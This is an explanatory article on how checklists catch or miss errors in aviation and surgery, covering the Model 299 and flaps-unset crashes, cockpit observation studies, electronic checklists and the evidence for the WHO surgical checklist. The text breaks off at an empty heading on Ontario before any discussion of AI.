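# Where checklists succeed and fail in aviation and surgery, and what this suggests about checklist feedback for AI

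## What a checklist is and which errors it catches

A checklist is a written or displayed list of items that a person or team confirms or carries out one by one. Checklists have been standard for pilots since the 1930s. Operating rooms adopted them in the 2000s, mainly through the World Health Organization's (WHO) 19-item surgical safety checklist. A decade after its launch, facilities in 70% of the world's countries reported using it, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. Checklists exist because trained people skip steps they already know, as happened in the accident that made checklists standard in aviation, so a checklist teaches them little.

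### The Model 299

On October 30, 1935, the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed to about 300 feet, stalled and fell back onto the field. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the pilot was Major Ployer Hill, an experienced test pilot who was flying the type for the first time. Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, sat behind him. Both died of their injuries.

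The Army's board of inquiry blamed the crash on a lock that had been left on, and found no fault in the structure or the engines, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935). The lock holds the rudder and elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) still while the aircraft is parked, so that wind cannot damage them. It held the elevators tilted slightly upward, which made little difference that a pilot could feel during the takeoff run. In the air, the force on the elevators grew with the square of the speed and pushed the nose up until the wings stalled. Pushing the control column forward made things worse, because it moved only the small trim tabs on the elevators, which also drove the nose up. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would have discovered the lock in time.

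The co-pilot, Lieutenant Donald Putt, survived. In a recollection published in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, Putt explained that the lock on earlier aircraft was a piece of wood with a red streamer, which anyone could see. The new bomber had internal pins, which the pilot released by stepping on a device in the cockpit. Neither pilot had done so. The crew was experienced and the step was simple, but the new design had removed the usual reminder.

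The Air Corps responded with checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists*, Boeing engineers Higgins and Boorman instead credit Boeing with writing the lists and say that these won it the bomber competition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Douglas won and Boeing received a consolation order for 13 aircraft, which fits better with the roughly 350 bombers that Douglas went on to build. Checklists were in scattered use before the crash, which made them normal practice. In 1918 a British squadron had a sheet of items to check on the Bristol Fighter, including oil pressure and engine temperature. But pilots mostly learned such drills by heart, as the Royal Air Force still required in 1937.

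The board of inquiry could not determine why the lock was on. Perhaps nobody tried to release it, the pilot pressed the handle only part of the way, or the handle went fully down and the pin stuck. A checklist item reading "controls unlocked", which the pilot answers from memory, catches only the first of these, while an item that makes the crew move the controls and watch the elevators respond catches all three.

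### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, distinguishes two ways a familiar task can go wrong. A slip is a wrong action, such as pressing the wrong button or reading the wrong gauge. A lapse is a forgotten action, such as a missed step in a procedure, and the Model 299's crew had one if Putt remembered correctly. Slips and lapses are both common in highly trained work, where people no longer need to concentrate on what they are doing, and the HSE says training cannot eliminate them.

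In a mistake, unlike a slip or lapse, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. A surgeon who misreads a patient's pain and skilfully removes a healthy appendix has made a mistake.

Lapses are also fairly predictable. In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, the psychologist James Reason (2002) had 95 people rate 15 steps that a photocopier user might leave out. The most likely omission was leaving the last original in the machine, as Reason had predicted. By then the user has the copies, so nothing prompts the final step. If designers can tell which steps people will drop, they can put a reminder there, and a reminder is enough because users already know what to do.

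A checklist is much less useful for catching mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. A surgical team with the wrong diagnosis can truthfully confirm the patient's name, the site, the antibiotic and every other item, and still perform an operation that the patient did not need. The checklist doesn't catch the error because its items assume that the plan is right.

Safety regulators divide the remedies in the same way. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, includes checklists among the remedies for slips and treats mistakes separately. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, recommends checklists for slips and lapses, and checks on staff competence for mistakes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Irish table is adapted from the British one and none of the three regulators measures how well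 checklists work on each kind of error. Conroy, Faught and colleagues (2023) state in *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* that most errors in medicine are slips and omissions, though they give no figure. If they are right, many hospital errors are of the kind that checklists can catch.

### Kinds of checklist

Crews run normal checklists at set points on every flight. The list before takeoff, for example, includes the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. Crews use an emergency checklist (called "non-normal" or "abnormal" in aviation and a "crisis checklist" in surgery) only when something has gone wrong. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) found that the two types have similar aims and differ mainly in how often crews use them. Pilots hardly ever need the emergency list, but they know that misusing it could turn a fault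 into an accident, and they do not always treat the normal list with the same respect.

Boeing's checklist for the forward cargo door on the 777 is a good example of an emergency checklist. A warning light comes on when the door is not secure, in which case cabin pressure could blow it out. The checklist, which was seven lines long in the late 2000s, has the crew lower the pressure partway, descend to 8,000 feet or the lowest safe altitude, and only then release the rest. Releasing all the pressure immediately, the obvious response, would leave everyone on board short of oxygen at cruising altitude.

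The cargo-door list complicates the division between lapses and mistakes. It protects a crew from a wrong plan because it contains a better one that engineers worked out beforehand. But the crew still has to recognize its situation and choose the right list, and the list won't catch a mistake at that stage.

The cargo-door list is also a read-do list, which means the crew reads each item and then carries it out. Most normal lists are do-confirm. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes a procedure in which a pilot first sets up the cockpit from memory in a fixed sequence, called a flow, and the crew then uses a shorter list to verify the most critical settings. Do-confirm gives the crew two chances to get a setting right. Degani and Wiener point out that read-do gives only one, so a missed step can easily go unnoticed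 after an interruption.

For emergencies, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, nevertheless prefers that pilots read each checklist item before doing it. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) quotes the FAA's instruction that inspectors should not accept the do-confirm method (which the FAA calls "do-verify") for emergency procedures unless the airline has substantial evidence that it works. This preference makes sense because pilots repeat the normal flow several times a day, while most never deal with a loose cargo door outside a simulator.

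Two people can carry out either method through what pilots call challenge and response. One pilot reads out "flaps", both look at the setting, and the other answers with what it shows, such as "15". Because both look, the first pilot can catch a wrong answer given from habit.

Some emergencies leave no time to open a checklist, so crews memorize certain steps, called memory items. When a cabin loses pressure, pilots put on their oxygen masks before looking for the checklist, because without oxygen they would soon be unable to read it. Memory items rely on the recall that checklists are meant to replace, and the FAA wants as few of them as possible, with fewer than three in any procedure and none that requires the pilot to choose between branches.

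### The WHO checklist

The surgical list has three pauses: a seven-item sign-in before anesthesia, a seven-item time-out just before the first incision, and a five-item sign-out before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm a fact, but others have no correct answer and work only if people talk.

| Pause | Items that confirm a fact | Items that start a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Identity, site, procedure and consent; marking of the site; anesthesia machine and drugs; pulse oximeter (which tracks blood oxygen); allergies | Risk of a difficult airway; risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood |
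| Time-out | Patient, procedure and place of incision; antibiotic within the last 60 minutes; images on display | Introductions by name and role; the surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; the anesthesia team's concerns; the nurses' concerns |
| Sign-out | Name of the procedure; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels | Equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

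The antibiotic item guards against a typical lapse. Surgical teams know that the drug must be given in the hour before the incision, yet when Columbus Children's Hospital in Ohio examined its records in 2005, more than a third of its appendectomy patients had not received the right antibiotic at the right time. The hospital put a short checklist on a whiteboard in each operating room, and nurses covered the scalpel with a small metal tent until the team had done the checks. Ten months later, every appendectomy patient got the drug on time. This was one hospital with no comparison group, and it also lectured its staff on the new routine, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checklist.

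The conversation items get the team to share what they know about a particular patient, since nobody can list every possible danger in advance. When surgeons in Toronto tried out an earlier checklist, one patient who was to stay awake under a spinal anesthetic could not speak and communicated by hand signals. The usual routine would have been to restrain the patient's arms. When the surgeon asked about special considerations, the anesthesiologist mentioned the signals, and the team left the arms free. No item on the list covered patients who cannot speak. Questions like this are the part of a checklist with some chance of exposing a mistake, because they invite someone to object to the plan.

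Items that call for discussion or introductions are also easier to skip. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, a study of Chinese hospitals, reports that teams at five sites confirmed the patient, procedure and incision in 94% of cases and the antibiotic in 98%. They discussed critical or non-routine steps in 47% and introduced themselves in 1.9%. China's health ministry had left some WHO items out of its own version of the list, which may explain part of the gap.

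### What belongs on the list

Degani and Wiener found that airlines disagreed about how long a checklist should be. A longer list verifies more of the aircraft's settings, but pilots on short routes run these lists three to ten times a day, and when the lists are long they may check only what they regard as "killer items". One airline's list for the DC-9 had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, and its pilots worried about poor checklist discipline. Two airlines flying the Boeing 757 required 50 and 13 items for that part of the flight. Boeing's rule for the 757 was to include only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and to leave out anything that the warning system already monitors.

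The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped draft the WHO list, sought Boeing's advice and reported it in *The Checklist Manifesto*. A checklist should include only steps that are dangerous to skip and that skilled people sometimes do skip. Telling the control tower about an emergency is vital, but Boeing left it off the cargo-door list because pilots virtually never forget it. Five to nine items is a common rule of thumb, but time is the firmer limit, because people start taking shortcuts after 60 to 90 seconds at any one pause. The pause should fall at a natural break in the work, and designers should expect the first draft to fail. When Gawande tried his first version, a nurse silently ticked every box because nothing on the sheet said to read it aloud, and the team had abandoned the list by the end of the day.

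Applying the test still takes judgment. The WHO group dropped checks against operating-room fires because there are only about a hundred a year in the United States, compared with some 300,000 surgical infections. It kept the checks against operating on the wrong patient, which is also very rare, because they were quick and several countries already used them.

The evidence behind the cockpit advice is mostly observational. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at a single airline, interviewed 15 pilots and read accident reports. They chose not to compile statistics from the reports, most of which did not record what kind of checklist error occurred. They also conceded that a minimal list's success is hard to measure in daily flying, and that such a list is even harder to defend after an accident.

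### Conditions for success

If this account is right, a checklist should work under four conditions. The first is that somebody already knows the right action and can write it as an item that a user can answer. "Antibiotic within the last 60 minutes" easily meets this condition, unlike "No unexpected problems."

The second is a skilled user. The cargo-door list leaves out calling the tower, briefing the cabin crew and choosing an airport, so a novice who followed it perfectly would end up at 8,000 feet without knowing what to do next. Conroy and colleagues therefore warn against using a checklist by itself as a teaching tool.

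Crews also need a fixed point at which to run the checklist. The FAA recommends tying it to an event that the crew cannot miss, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet short of the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway. If pilots can run the list at any time while taxiing, they may rush it or forget it.

Finally, a checklist helps only if there is enough time to read it. In 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines 747 climbing out of Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The door went from unlatched to open in no more than 1.5 seconds, too fast for any checklist to help. Boeing later added extra latches and a warning light that comes on when one of them fails. The remaining latches hold the door long enough for the crew to read a seven-line checklist.

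## Skipped steps on routine flights

Setting the flaps for takeoff is close to an ideal checklist item. Pilots know how to do it, they look up the right setting before each flight, and they have several minutes on the ground to check it. An airliner that takes off without flaps may be unable to climb, so no crew would skip the step on purpose. Yet airline crews tried to take off with the flaps unset at Detroit in 1987, at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 and at Madrid in 2008, and all three aircraft crashed.

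### Northwest 255

On August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix, crashed 14 seconds after leaving the runway at Detroit. Of the 155 people on board, only a four-year-old girl survived, and two people died on the ground. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the probable cause was that the crew did not use the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps.

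Under the airline's procedure, the crew had two chances to set the flaps correctly. Once the aircraft was clear of the parking ramp, the first officer extended them, without having to tell the captain. The captain then called for the taxi checklist. The first officer read out "flaps" and checked the handle, the position indicator and the light for the slats (panels on the front edge of the wing that extend along with the flaps). The first officer then stated the setting, and the captain checked the indicator and repeated it. If the captain forgot to call for the checklist, the first officer had to ask about it.

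The crew was running late that evening, and the flight's last stop, in California, had a curfew. The airport had just reversed the direction of its takeoffs, so the crew's performance figures were for the wrong runways. At about the time he would normally have extended the flaps, the first officer was listening to the new airport information on the radio. The captain then asked whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway, the shortest of the three available, and the first officer checked a manual. The captain also missed a turn, and the first officer had to get a new route from the controller.

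By the time the crew had dealt with all this, the aircraft was well past where crews usually ran the taxi checklist. The cockpit recorder had picked up remarks about takeoff speeds and trim, both items on the list, but neither pilot called for the list or read it out. The NTSB believed that both pilots thought they had already finished it.

At the start of the takeoff, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, would not engage because the crew had missed another step on the taxi list. The pilots got it working before the aircraft reached 100 knots and continued the takeoff. The stall warning began as the wheels left the ground. The aircraft rolled from side to side, and its left wing hit a light pole about half a mile beyond the runway. If the crew had extended only the slats, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 500 feet.

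An alarm should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps retracted, but it had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the power loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat, but could not determine whether someone had opened it, it had tripped, or it had stopped conducting while it looked closed. The crew's checklist before engine start included the circuit breakers, and the first officer spent no more than two seconds on them. The breaker may have opened later, so a slower look might not have helped.

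The airline had also removed a second check of the flaps. Republic Airlines, which Northwest bought in 1986, had listed the flaps on both the taxi and before-takeoff checklists since May 1985, as a temporary measure while it moved the item to the taxi checklist. In December 1986, eight months before the crash, the FAA approved a change that dropped the flaps from the before-takeoff checklist. The crew of Flight 255 went through that checklist, though not quite in the prescribed way, so a flaps item there would have given them another chance to catch the error. Degani and Wiener point out that the NTSB had recommended in 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps, that checklists remind crews of every critical item immediately before takeoff.

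### Delta 1141 and Spanair 5022

A second flaps item helps only if somebody looks at the flaps. The crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 that crashed just after lifting off from Dallas-Fort Worth, did run the item. Degani and Wiener recount that the second officer read out "flaps" and the first officer gave the correct reply, "fifteen fifteen green light", which covers the flap handle, the indicator dial and the slat light. But the flaps and slats were retracted. Investigators measured less than a second between the challenge and the reply on the cockpit recording, which left little time to look at all three. The takeoff alarm failed on this aircraft as well.

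On August 20, 2008, Spanair Flight 5022, the same model of aircraft as Northwest's, crashed while trying to take off from Madrid with its flaps unset. Again, no alarm sounded. Dismukes and Berman (2008) discuss the crash alongside the two American ones in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*. They also reviewed 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist that covered it.

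All three flap accidents happened only because an alarm failed in addition to the two human failures, so pilots probably leave the flaps unset far more often than aircraft crash as a result. Pilots have reported abandoning many takeoffs after the alarm sounded because a critical control was not set.

### Observing ordinary flights

Accident reports cover flights on which the defenses failed, so they provide little information about how pilots use checklists when nothing goes wrong. In two studies for NASA, a researcher rode in the cockpit's spare seat on ordinary airline flights.

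Degani and Wiener began their study after the Detroit crash, when the NTSB asked for research on whether some ways of presenting a checklist work better than others. They observed about 140 hours of flying on Boeing 737s and 757s, and the crews did not know what they were looking for. On several night flights the pilot took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Other pilots reached out, touched the card and recited the list without picking it up. Some read out several items at once and got several answers back together. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, so only one person checked the setting. Pilots also often answered the moment they heard an item, especially on a busy approach. Some of these pilots looked over the settings after finishing the list, which works as a safeguard if nothing interrupts them first. The researchers did not count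 these habits, so their study can't show how common each one was.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 flights that Berman, an airline pilot, observed at three airlines in six types of aircraft. He noted every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small, and counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were in monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions), 314 were in flying the aircraft and setting it up, and 194 were in using checklists.

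| What went wrong with the checklist | Cases in 60 flights |
|---|---|
| The crew skipped the setup from memory and used the list to do the steps | 48 |
| A pilot answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| The crew left out an item, answered it incompletely, or did not call the list complete | 42 |
| A pilot called for or started the list at a bad moment | 31 |
| A pilot recited the list from memory | 17 |
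| A pilot did not call for the list | 13 |

Crews corrected 28 of the 194 checklist deviations (14%), compared with 18% of deviations of all kinds. When one pilot failed to call for a checklist, the other suggested it in 10 of 13 cases. When a crew skipped the setup and went straight to the list, somebody corrected it in 1 of 48 cases. Pilots can easily notice that a checklist is missing, but a checklist read aloud sounds much the same whether or not anyone is looking at the switches. Captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying the aircraft, while first officers corrected 12% of the captains'.

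On the 31 flights whose outcomes the researchers analyzed in detail, 89% of these deviations had no visible effect, and 8.5% left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong airspeed or an unset system. Crews also had many opportunities for error. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at probably well under one percent. But the deviations were spread unevenly, with at most two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards, which suggests that the crews' habits explain part of the difference.

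These numbers are less reliable than they look. Berman worked alone, so nobody could check the counts, and he used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item. He noticed more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best. The crews knew he was watching and may have been more careful than usual. The correction rate is low partly because the study recorded trivial deviations, which pilots may have noticed and let pass. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier audit of airline flights and 63% in an earlier simulator study.

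Nobody has run a controlled trial of whether checklists prevent crashes. US regulations require checklists on every airline flight, so there is no comparison group, and crashes are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights. The evidence for cockpit checklists comes from accident investigations, observation and simulators. Observers sometimes see a checklist catch an error. On one of Berman's flights, the captain forgot to tune a navigation radio for the landing, and the approach checklist caught it. A NASA psychologist also testified after the Detroit crash that simulator crews who followed checklist procedures correctly tended to make fewer errors. Disciplined crews might make fewer errors anyway, so the simulator result is weak evidence that checklists reduce errors.

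### How a step gets lost

A paper checklist has no marker showing how far the crew has got, so after an interruption the pilot has to remember the place. A radio call or a question from a flight attendant can easily make the pilot forget it. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose crew stopped partway through the engine-start list to wait for fuel and never returned to the fuel item, the only mention of fuel on any of their checklists. While taxiing, the pilot glanced at the gauges and thought they looked about right, but at cruising altitude they no longer looked right.

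Some airlines tell pilots to say "hold" and name the current item when they pause a checklist, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did so. One airline has crews restart the list from the top, which is reasonable only when the list is short. Many pilots keep a thumb on the current item. Marking the place probably matters a lot, since researchers studying nuclear power plants estimated that operators omit about 1% of items when a list has no way to check them off, and about 0.3% when it does.

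Pilots sometimes put an item off deliberately and then forget it. In 1983 both engines of a Republic DC-9-82 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The main tanks were empty, while the center tank still held all the fuel the flight needed. Shortly after takeoff a knob had come off the autopilot, distracting both pilots, and the captain had called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer decided to run part of it and pause until the flaps and slats were retracted. After the command to retract them and a radio call to change frequency, the first officer resumed the checklist but apparently left the center tank's pumps off. The engines restarted at about 12,000 feet, and the crew landed safely in Las Vegas.

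Crews can also forget to start a checklist when no fixed event prompts it. Closing the cabin door prompts the before-start list, but Northwest's taxi checklist had no such prompt. The familiar stretch of taxiway just outside the ramp usually reminded pilots to run it, but on Flight 255 the plane passed that stretch while the first officer was busy with the runway change. A NASA study of pilots' memory failures (Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, 2003) used four categories, which were absent cues, monitoring, habit and poorly formed intentions. It found 75 memory failures in a random sample of 1,299 incident reports. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the share (about 6%) isn't a rate per flight.

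Pilots can also answer a checklist item from habit. A pilot who has seen the flaps at the right setting on thousands of flights may see them there when they are not. On a 95-degree day, one crew worked out that its aircraft needed flaps 5 for takeoff instead of the usual flaps 1. Both pilots agreed, but then set up for flaps 1 and confirmed that setting on the checklist. One of them noticed the mistake halfway down the runway. Dismukes and Berman add that pilots can mistake a memory of setting a switch on an earlier flight, perhaps only hours before, for a memory of setting it on the current one. A brief glance is not enough either, because a person's eyes must rest on an item for about 0.3 seconds to take it in.

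In 2005 this kind of error may have contributed to the deaths of all 121 people on a Helios Airways Boeing 737. Somebody, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressurization on manual. The pilots missed it when they set up the cockpit, and again on both the before-start and after-takeoff checklists. They then passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel.

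A second pilot protects against these errors only if they check separately. On Flight 255 the first officer had taken over the captain's job of starting the checklists. The NTSB concluded that the captain had come to depend on this, so when the first officer was distracted, nobody caught the omission. Neither pilot seemed uncomfortable with this, and the investigators suspected both had worked the same way with other colleagues.

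Multiplying the failure rates of a task and its backup gives the combined risk only if the two fail independently. If a crew forgets the flaps on one flight in 10,000 and the checklist misses unset flaps one time in 100, independent failures would coincide on one flight in a million. At Detroit, the same few minutes of distraction delayed the flaps and disrupted the checklist, so the combined risk on a flight like that is much higher.

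### Electronic checklists

A paper card can't show which items are done, store a skipped item for later, or detect that a pilot has given a wrong answer. Electronic checklists can do the first two, and those connected to the aircraft's sensors can also detect wrong answers on the items they sense. On one manufacturer's version, items that are already set appear in green and the rest in white, so the crew can go straight to what is left. The Airbus A320's ECAM display lists takeoff and landing items and clears each one when the aircraft senses that the crew has done it.

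In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) reviewed two decades of airline accidents to judge how effective electronic checklists would be, and argued that they reduce or eliminate several errors of the paper method, including skipped lists and skipped items. Boorman worked for Boeing, which had an interest in the answer. Past accidents can also show only what a new device might have prevented, not the errors it might introduce. Experiments support the basic claim that electronic checklists reduce errors. Degani and Wiener describe one from 1980 in which a computer display that dimmed finished items led to fewer errors than paper and took less time. In a simulator two years later, a version that sensed the state of the aircraft also reduced errors, but pilots were slower with it. The experimenters expected training or a better keyboard to fix that.

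Electronic checklists would not prevent all the omissions seen with paper ones. A sensor that confirms only that the flaps are at a takeoff setting would have accepted flaps 1 on the day the aircraft needed flaps 5. Some systems also don't remind the crew to open a checklist, and the failure at Detroit was that the crew never started one. In 2010 Dismukes and Berman wrote that the next generation of systems would warn crews about several, but not yet all, unfinished checklists before the next phase of flight. Only one of the 60 flights they observed had an electronic checklist, so they could not compare it with paper in daily use.

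Designers also have to decide how much of the checking to leave to the pilots. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe two versions that NASA built into a flight simulator. In one, the crew had to acknowledge every item by hand, and in the other, the computer marked items complete by itself. The manual version keeps the pilots looking at each item but gives them more work, while the automatic version leaves them less reason to look. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, cautioned, based on a simulated engine shutdown, that electronic lists may solve some problems but create others. Guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, does not settle on a single best design, because so much depends on the rest of the cockpit, the workload and the pilot's training.

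One likely new error is that pilots set up the cockpit less carefully because they expect the computer to catch what they miss. Wiener, who testified at the hearing on the Detroit crash, called this the "primary backup inversion". Airlines require the pilot who is not flying to call out "a thousand to go" before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, and a chime sounds with 700 feet to go as a backup. According to Wiener, pilots wait for the chime and then make the call. Two decades later, Berman observed 60 flights and saw pilots omit this call or make it only after the chime 137 times.

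Crews had begun to use the takeoff alarm in the same way. Some DC-9-82 pilots at Northwest told the NTSB that they advanced a throttle while taxiing and took silence to mean the aircraft was ready for takeoff. The investigators found no sign that the crew of Flight 255 had relied on the alarm. If the crew had tried the throttle test, the alarm would have stayed silent whatever the position of the flaps, because it had no power.

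## Whether the surgical checklist reduces deaths

Deaths after surgery are common enough that researchers can measure whether a checklist reduces them, while airline crashes are too rare for this. In 2009, researchers reported that these deaths had fallen by nearly half in eight hospitals that adopted the WHO checklist. Ten years later, two of those researchers were still arguing in print with two other surgeons about whether the evidence showed that the checklist saves lives.

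The case for the checklist combines five claims, and it is possible to accept some and doubt the rest:

- Many deaths and complications after surgery are preventable with steps that surgical teams already know.
- Teams often skip these steps, and skip fewer of them when they use the checklist.
- Fewer patients die once a hospital has adopted the checklist.
- The checklist causes that fall, rather than something else that changed at the same time.
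- The checklist also works in ordinary hospitals that adopt it because they have to.

### Preventable deaths and skipped steps

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the study that made the checklist famous, cites evidence that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable. In earlier research, for example, giving the right antibiotic on time cut wound infections by 33% to 88%.

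In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) infer from an earlier study by Gawande of hospitals in Colorado and Utah that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. If so, a checklist that halved deaths would have to prevent more of them than perfect care could. This is a good argument against an effect that large in American hospitals, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Hospitals that lack basic precautions may also have more to gain.

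It is easier to show that teams skip steps than that the checklist reduces deaths. Haynes and colleagues tracked six steps: assessing the patient's airway, using a pulse oximeter, placing enough intravenous lines when heavy bleeding was likely, giving the antibiotic in time, confirming the patient and site aloud, and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards. The checklist programme clearly changed what teams did, but more than 40% of patients still missed at least one step.

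### Eight hospitals

The study ran from October 2007 to September 2008 in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital recorded the outcomes of roughly 500 patients, introduced the checklist over one week to a month, and then recorded the outcomes of about 500 more. This before-and-after design had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual. The researchers judged that they could not randomize operating rooms within a hospital, because staff and their habits would have moved between rooms.

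Of the 3,733 patients in the first period, 1.5% died in the hospital within 30 days of surgery, compared with 0.8% of the 3,955 in the second. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The fall in mortality was based on about 90 deaths across both periods, but the WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks. "There should be no time wasted in introducing these checklists," Gawande said in Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

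The results for each hospital are less clear than the totals. In this table, hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries, and each cell gives the percentage of patients before and after the checklist.

| Hospital | Received all six steps | Had a major complication | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 11.6 → 7.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 7.8 → 6.3 | 1.1 → 0.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 13.5 → 9.7 | 0.8 → 1.4 |
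| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 5.5 | 1.4 → 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 10.1 → 9.7 | 3.6 → 1.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 12.4 → 8.0 | 2.1 → 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 6.1 → 3.6 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The hospitals where practice changed most did not improve most, although they should have if the checklist works by getting teams to do the steps. At hospital 2, the share of patients receiving all six steps rose from almost none to more than half, but complications barely fell. Complications fell the most at hospital 5, where no patient received all six steps in either period. The combined measure hides a real change there. Timely antibiotics rose from 29.8% to 96.2% of patients and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is the clearest case in the study of a checklist preventing harm.

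The improvement at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Its teams were already doing nearly everything, and the share of patients who got their antibiotic on time fell from 98.1% to 96.9%, yet wound infections halved. The parts of the checklist that get people talking, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have made the difference. The improvement could also be due to chance or to the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know that someone is studying them. The researchers found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, which counts against the idea that an observer's presence caused it. But the staff would have known about the study during every operation.

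The drop in deaths was also much clearer in the poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Haynes and colleagues considered whether surgery was getting safer anyway. They kept the study under a year and noted that a large American database showed no substantial change in deaths or complications during 2007. This is convincing evidence against a background trend, since no plausible one halves deaths within a year. But it doesn't rule out effects from whatever else changed in the operating rooms when the study began. For example, three of the hospitals began giving the antibiotic in the operating room instead of on the ward, and the lead investigators visited every site.

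### A longer checklist and a randomized trial

A Dutch study published in 2010 compared six hospitals that adopted the SURPASS checklist with five that did not. SURPASS is much longer than the WHO checklist and follows the patient from admission to discharge, on the grounds that more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room. In the hospitals that adopted it, in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, the same figures as in the WHO study, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 15.4% to 10.6%. Outcomes did not change in the comparison hospitals, so a national trend can't explain the result. But the researchers did not randomize the hospitals, and the study provides little evidence on whether the WHO's 19-item operating-room checklist would have the same effect.

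Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomized trial of the WHO checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one with 1,100 beds and one with 300. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which five surgical specialties started without the checklist and switched to it one at a time, in random order, three to four weeks apart, until all were using it. Because some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, researchers can separate its effect from other changes over time. The design also avoids permanently withholding the checklist from anyone, which many doctors by then considered unethical.

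Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The main objection is that this comparison leaves out 820 of the 3,083 operations performed after the switch, because in those the team used only part of the checklist or none of it. Randomized trials normally keep everybody in their assigned group (the intention-to-treat rule), because people who don't follow a treatment tend to differ from those who do.

The exclusions matter less than the objection suggests. Haugen and colleagues report a complication rate of 12.4% for all 3,083 operations. Together with the 11.5% rate among operations with a full checklist, this implies that about 15% of the excluded operations led to complications. That is higher than 11.5%, as one would expect if teams skip the checklist in difficult cases, but still lower than 19.9%.

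The mix of patients is a bigger problem. Randomizing only five specialties does little to balance the groups, and orthopedics switched first, so orthopedic operations were 55% of those with the checklist and 33% of those without it. Orthopedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, age, illness and urgency, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.59 to 2.40), but they ran that adjustment on the smaller group, without the 820. Another problem is that surgeons and ward doctors entered the complication codes, and the surgeons almost certainly knew whether they were using the checklist.

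The trial was much too small to show whether the checklist reduced deaths. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which is compatible with chance (P = 0.15). It fell from 1.9% to 0.2% in the smaller hospital, but only from 1.4% to 1.3% in the larger one. Haugen and colleagues had planned for a fall from 8% to 6%, rates several times higher than those they found. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 5,600 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, and this one had about 1,800 and 2,000.

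### Ontario

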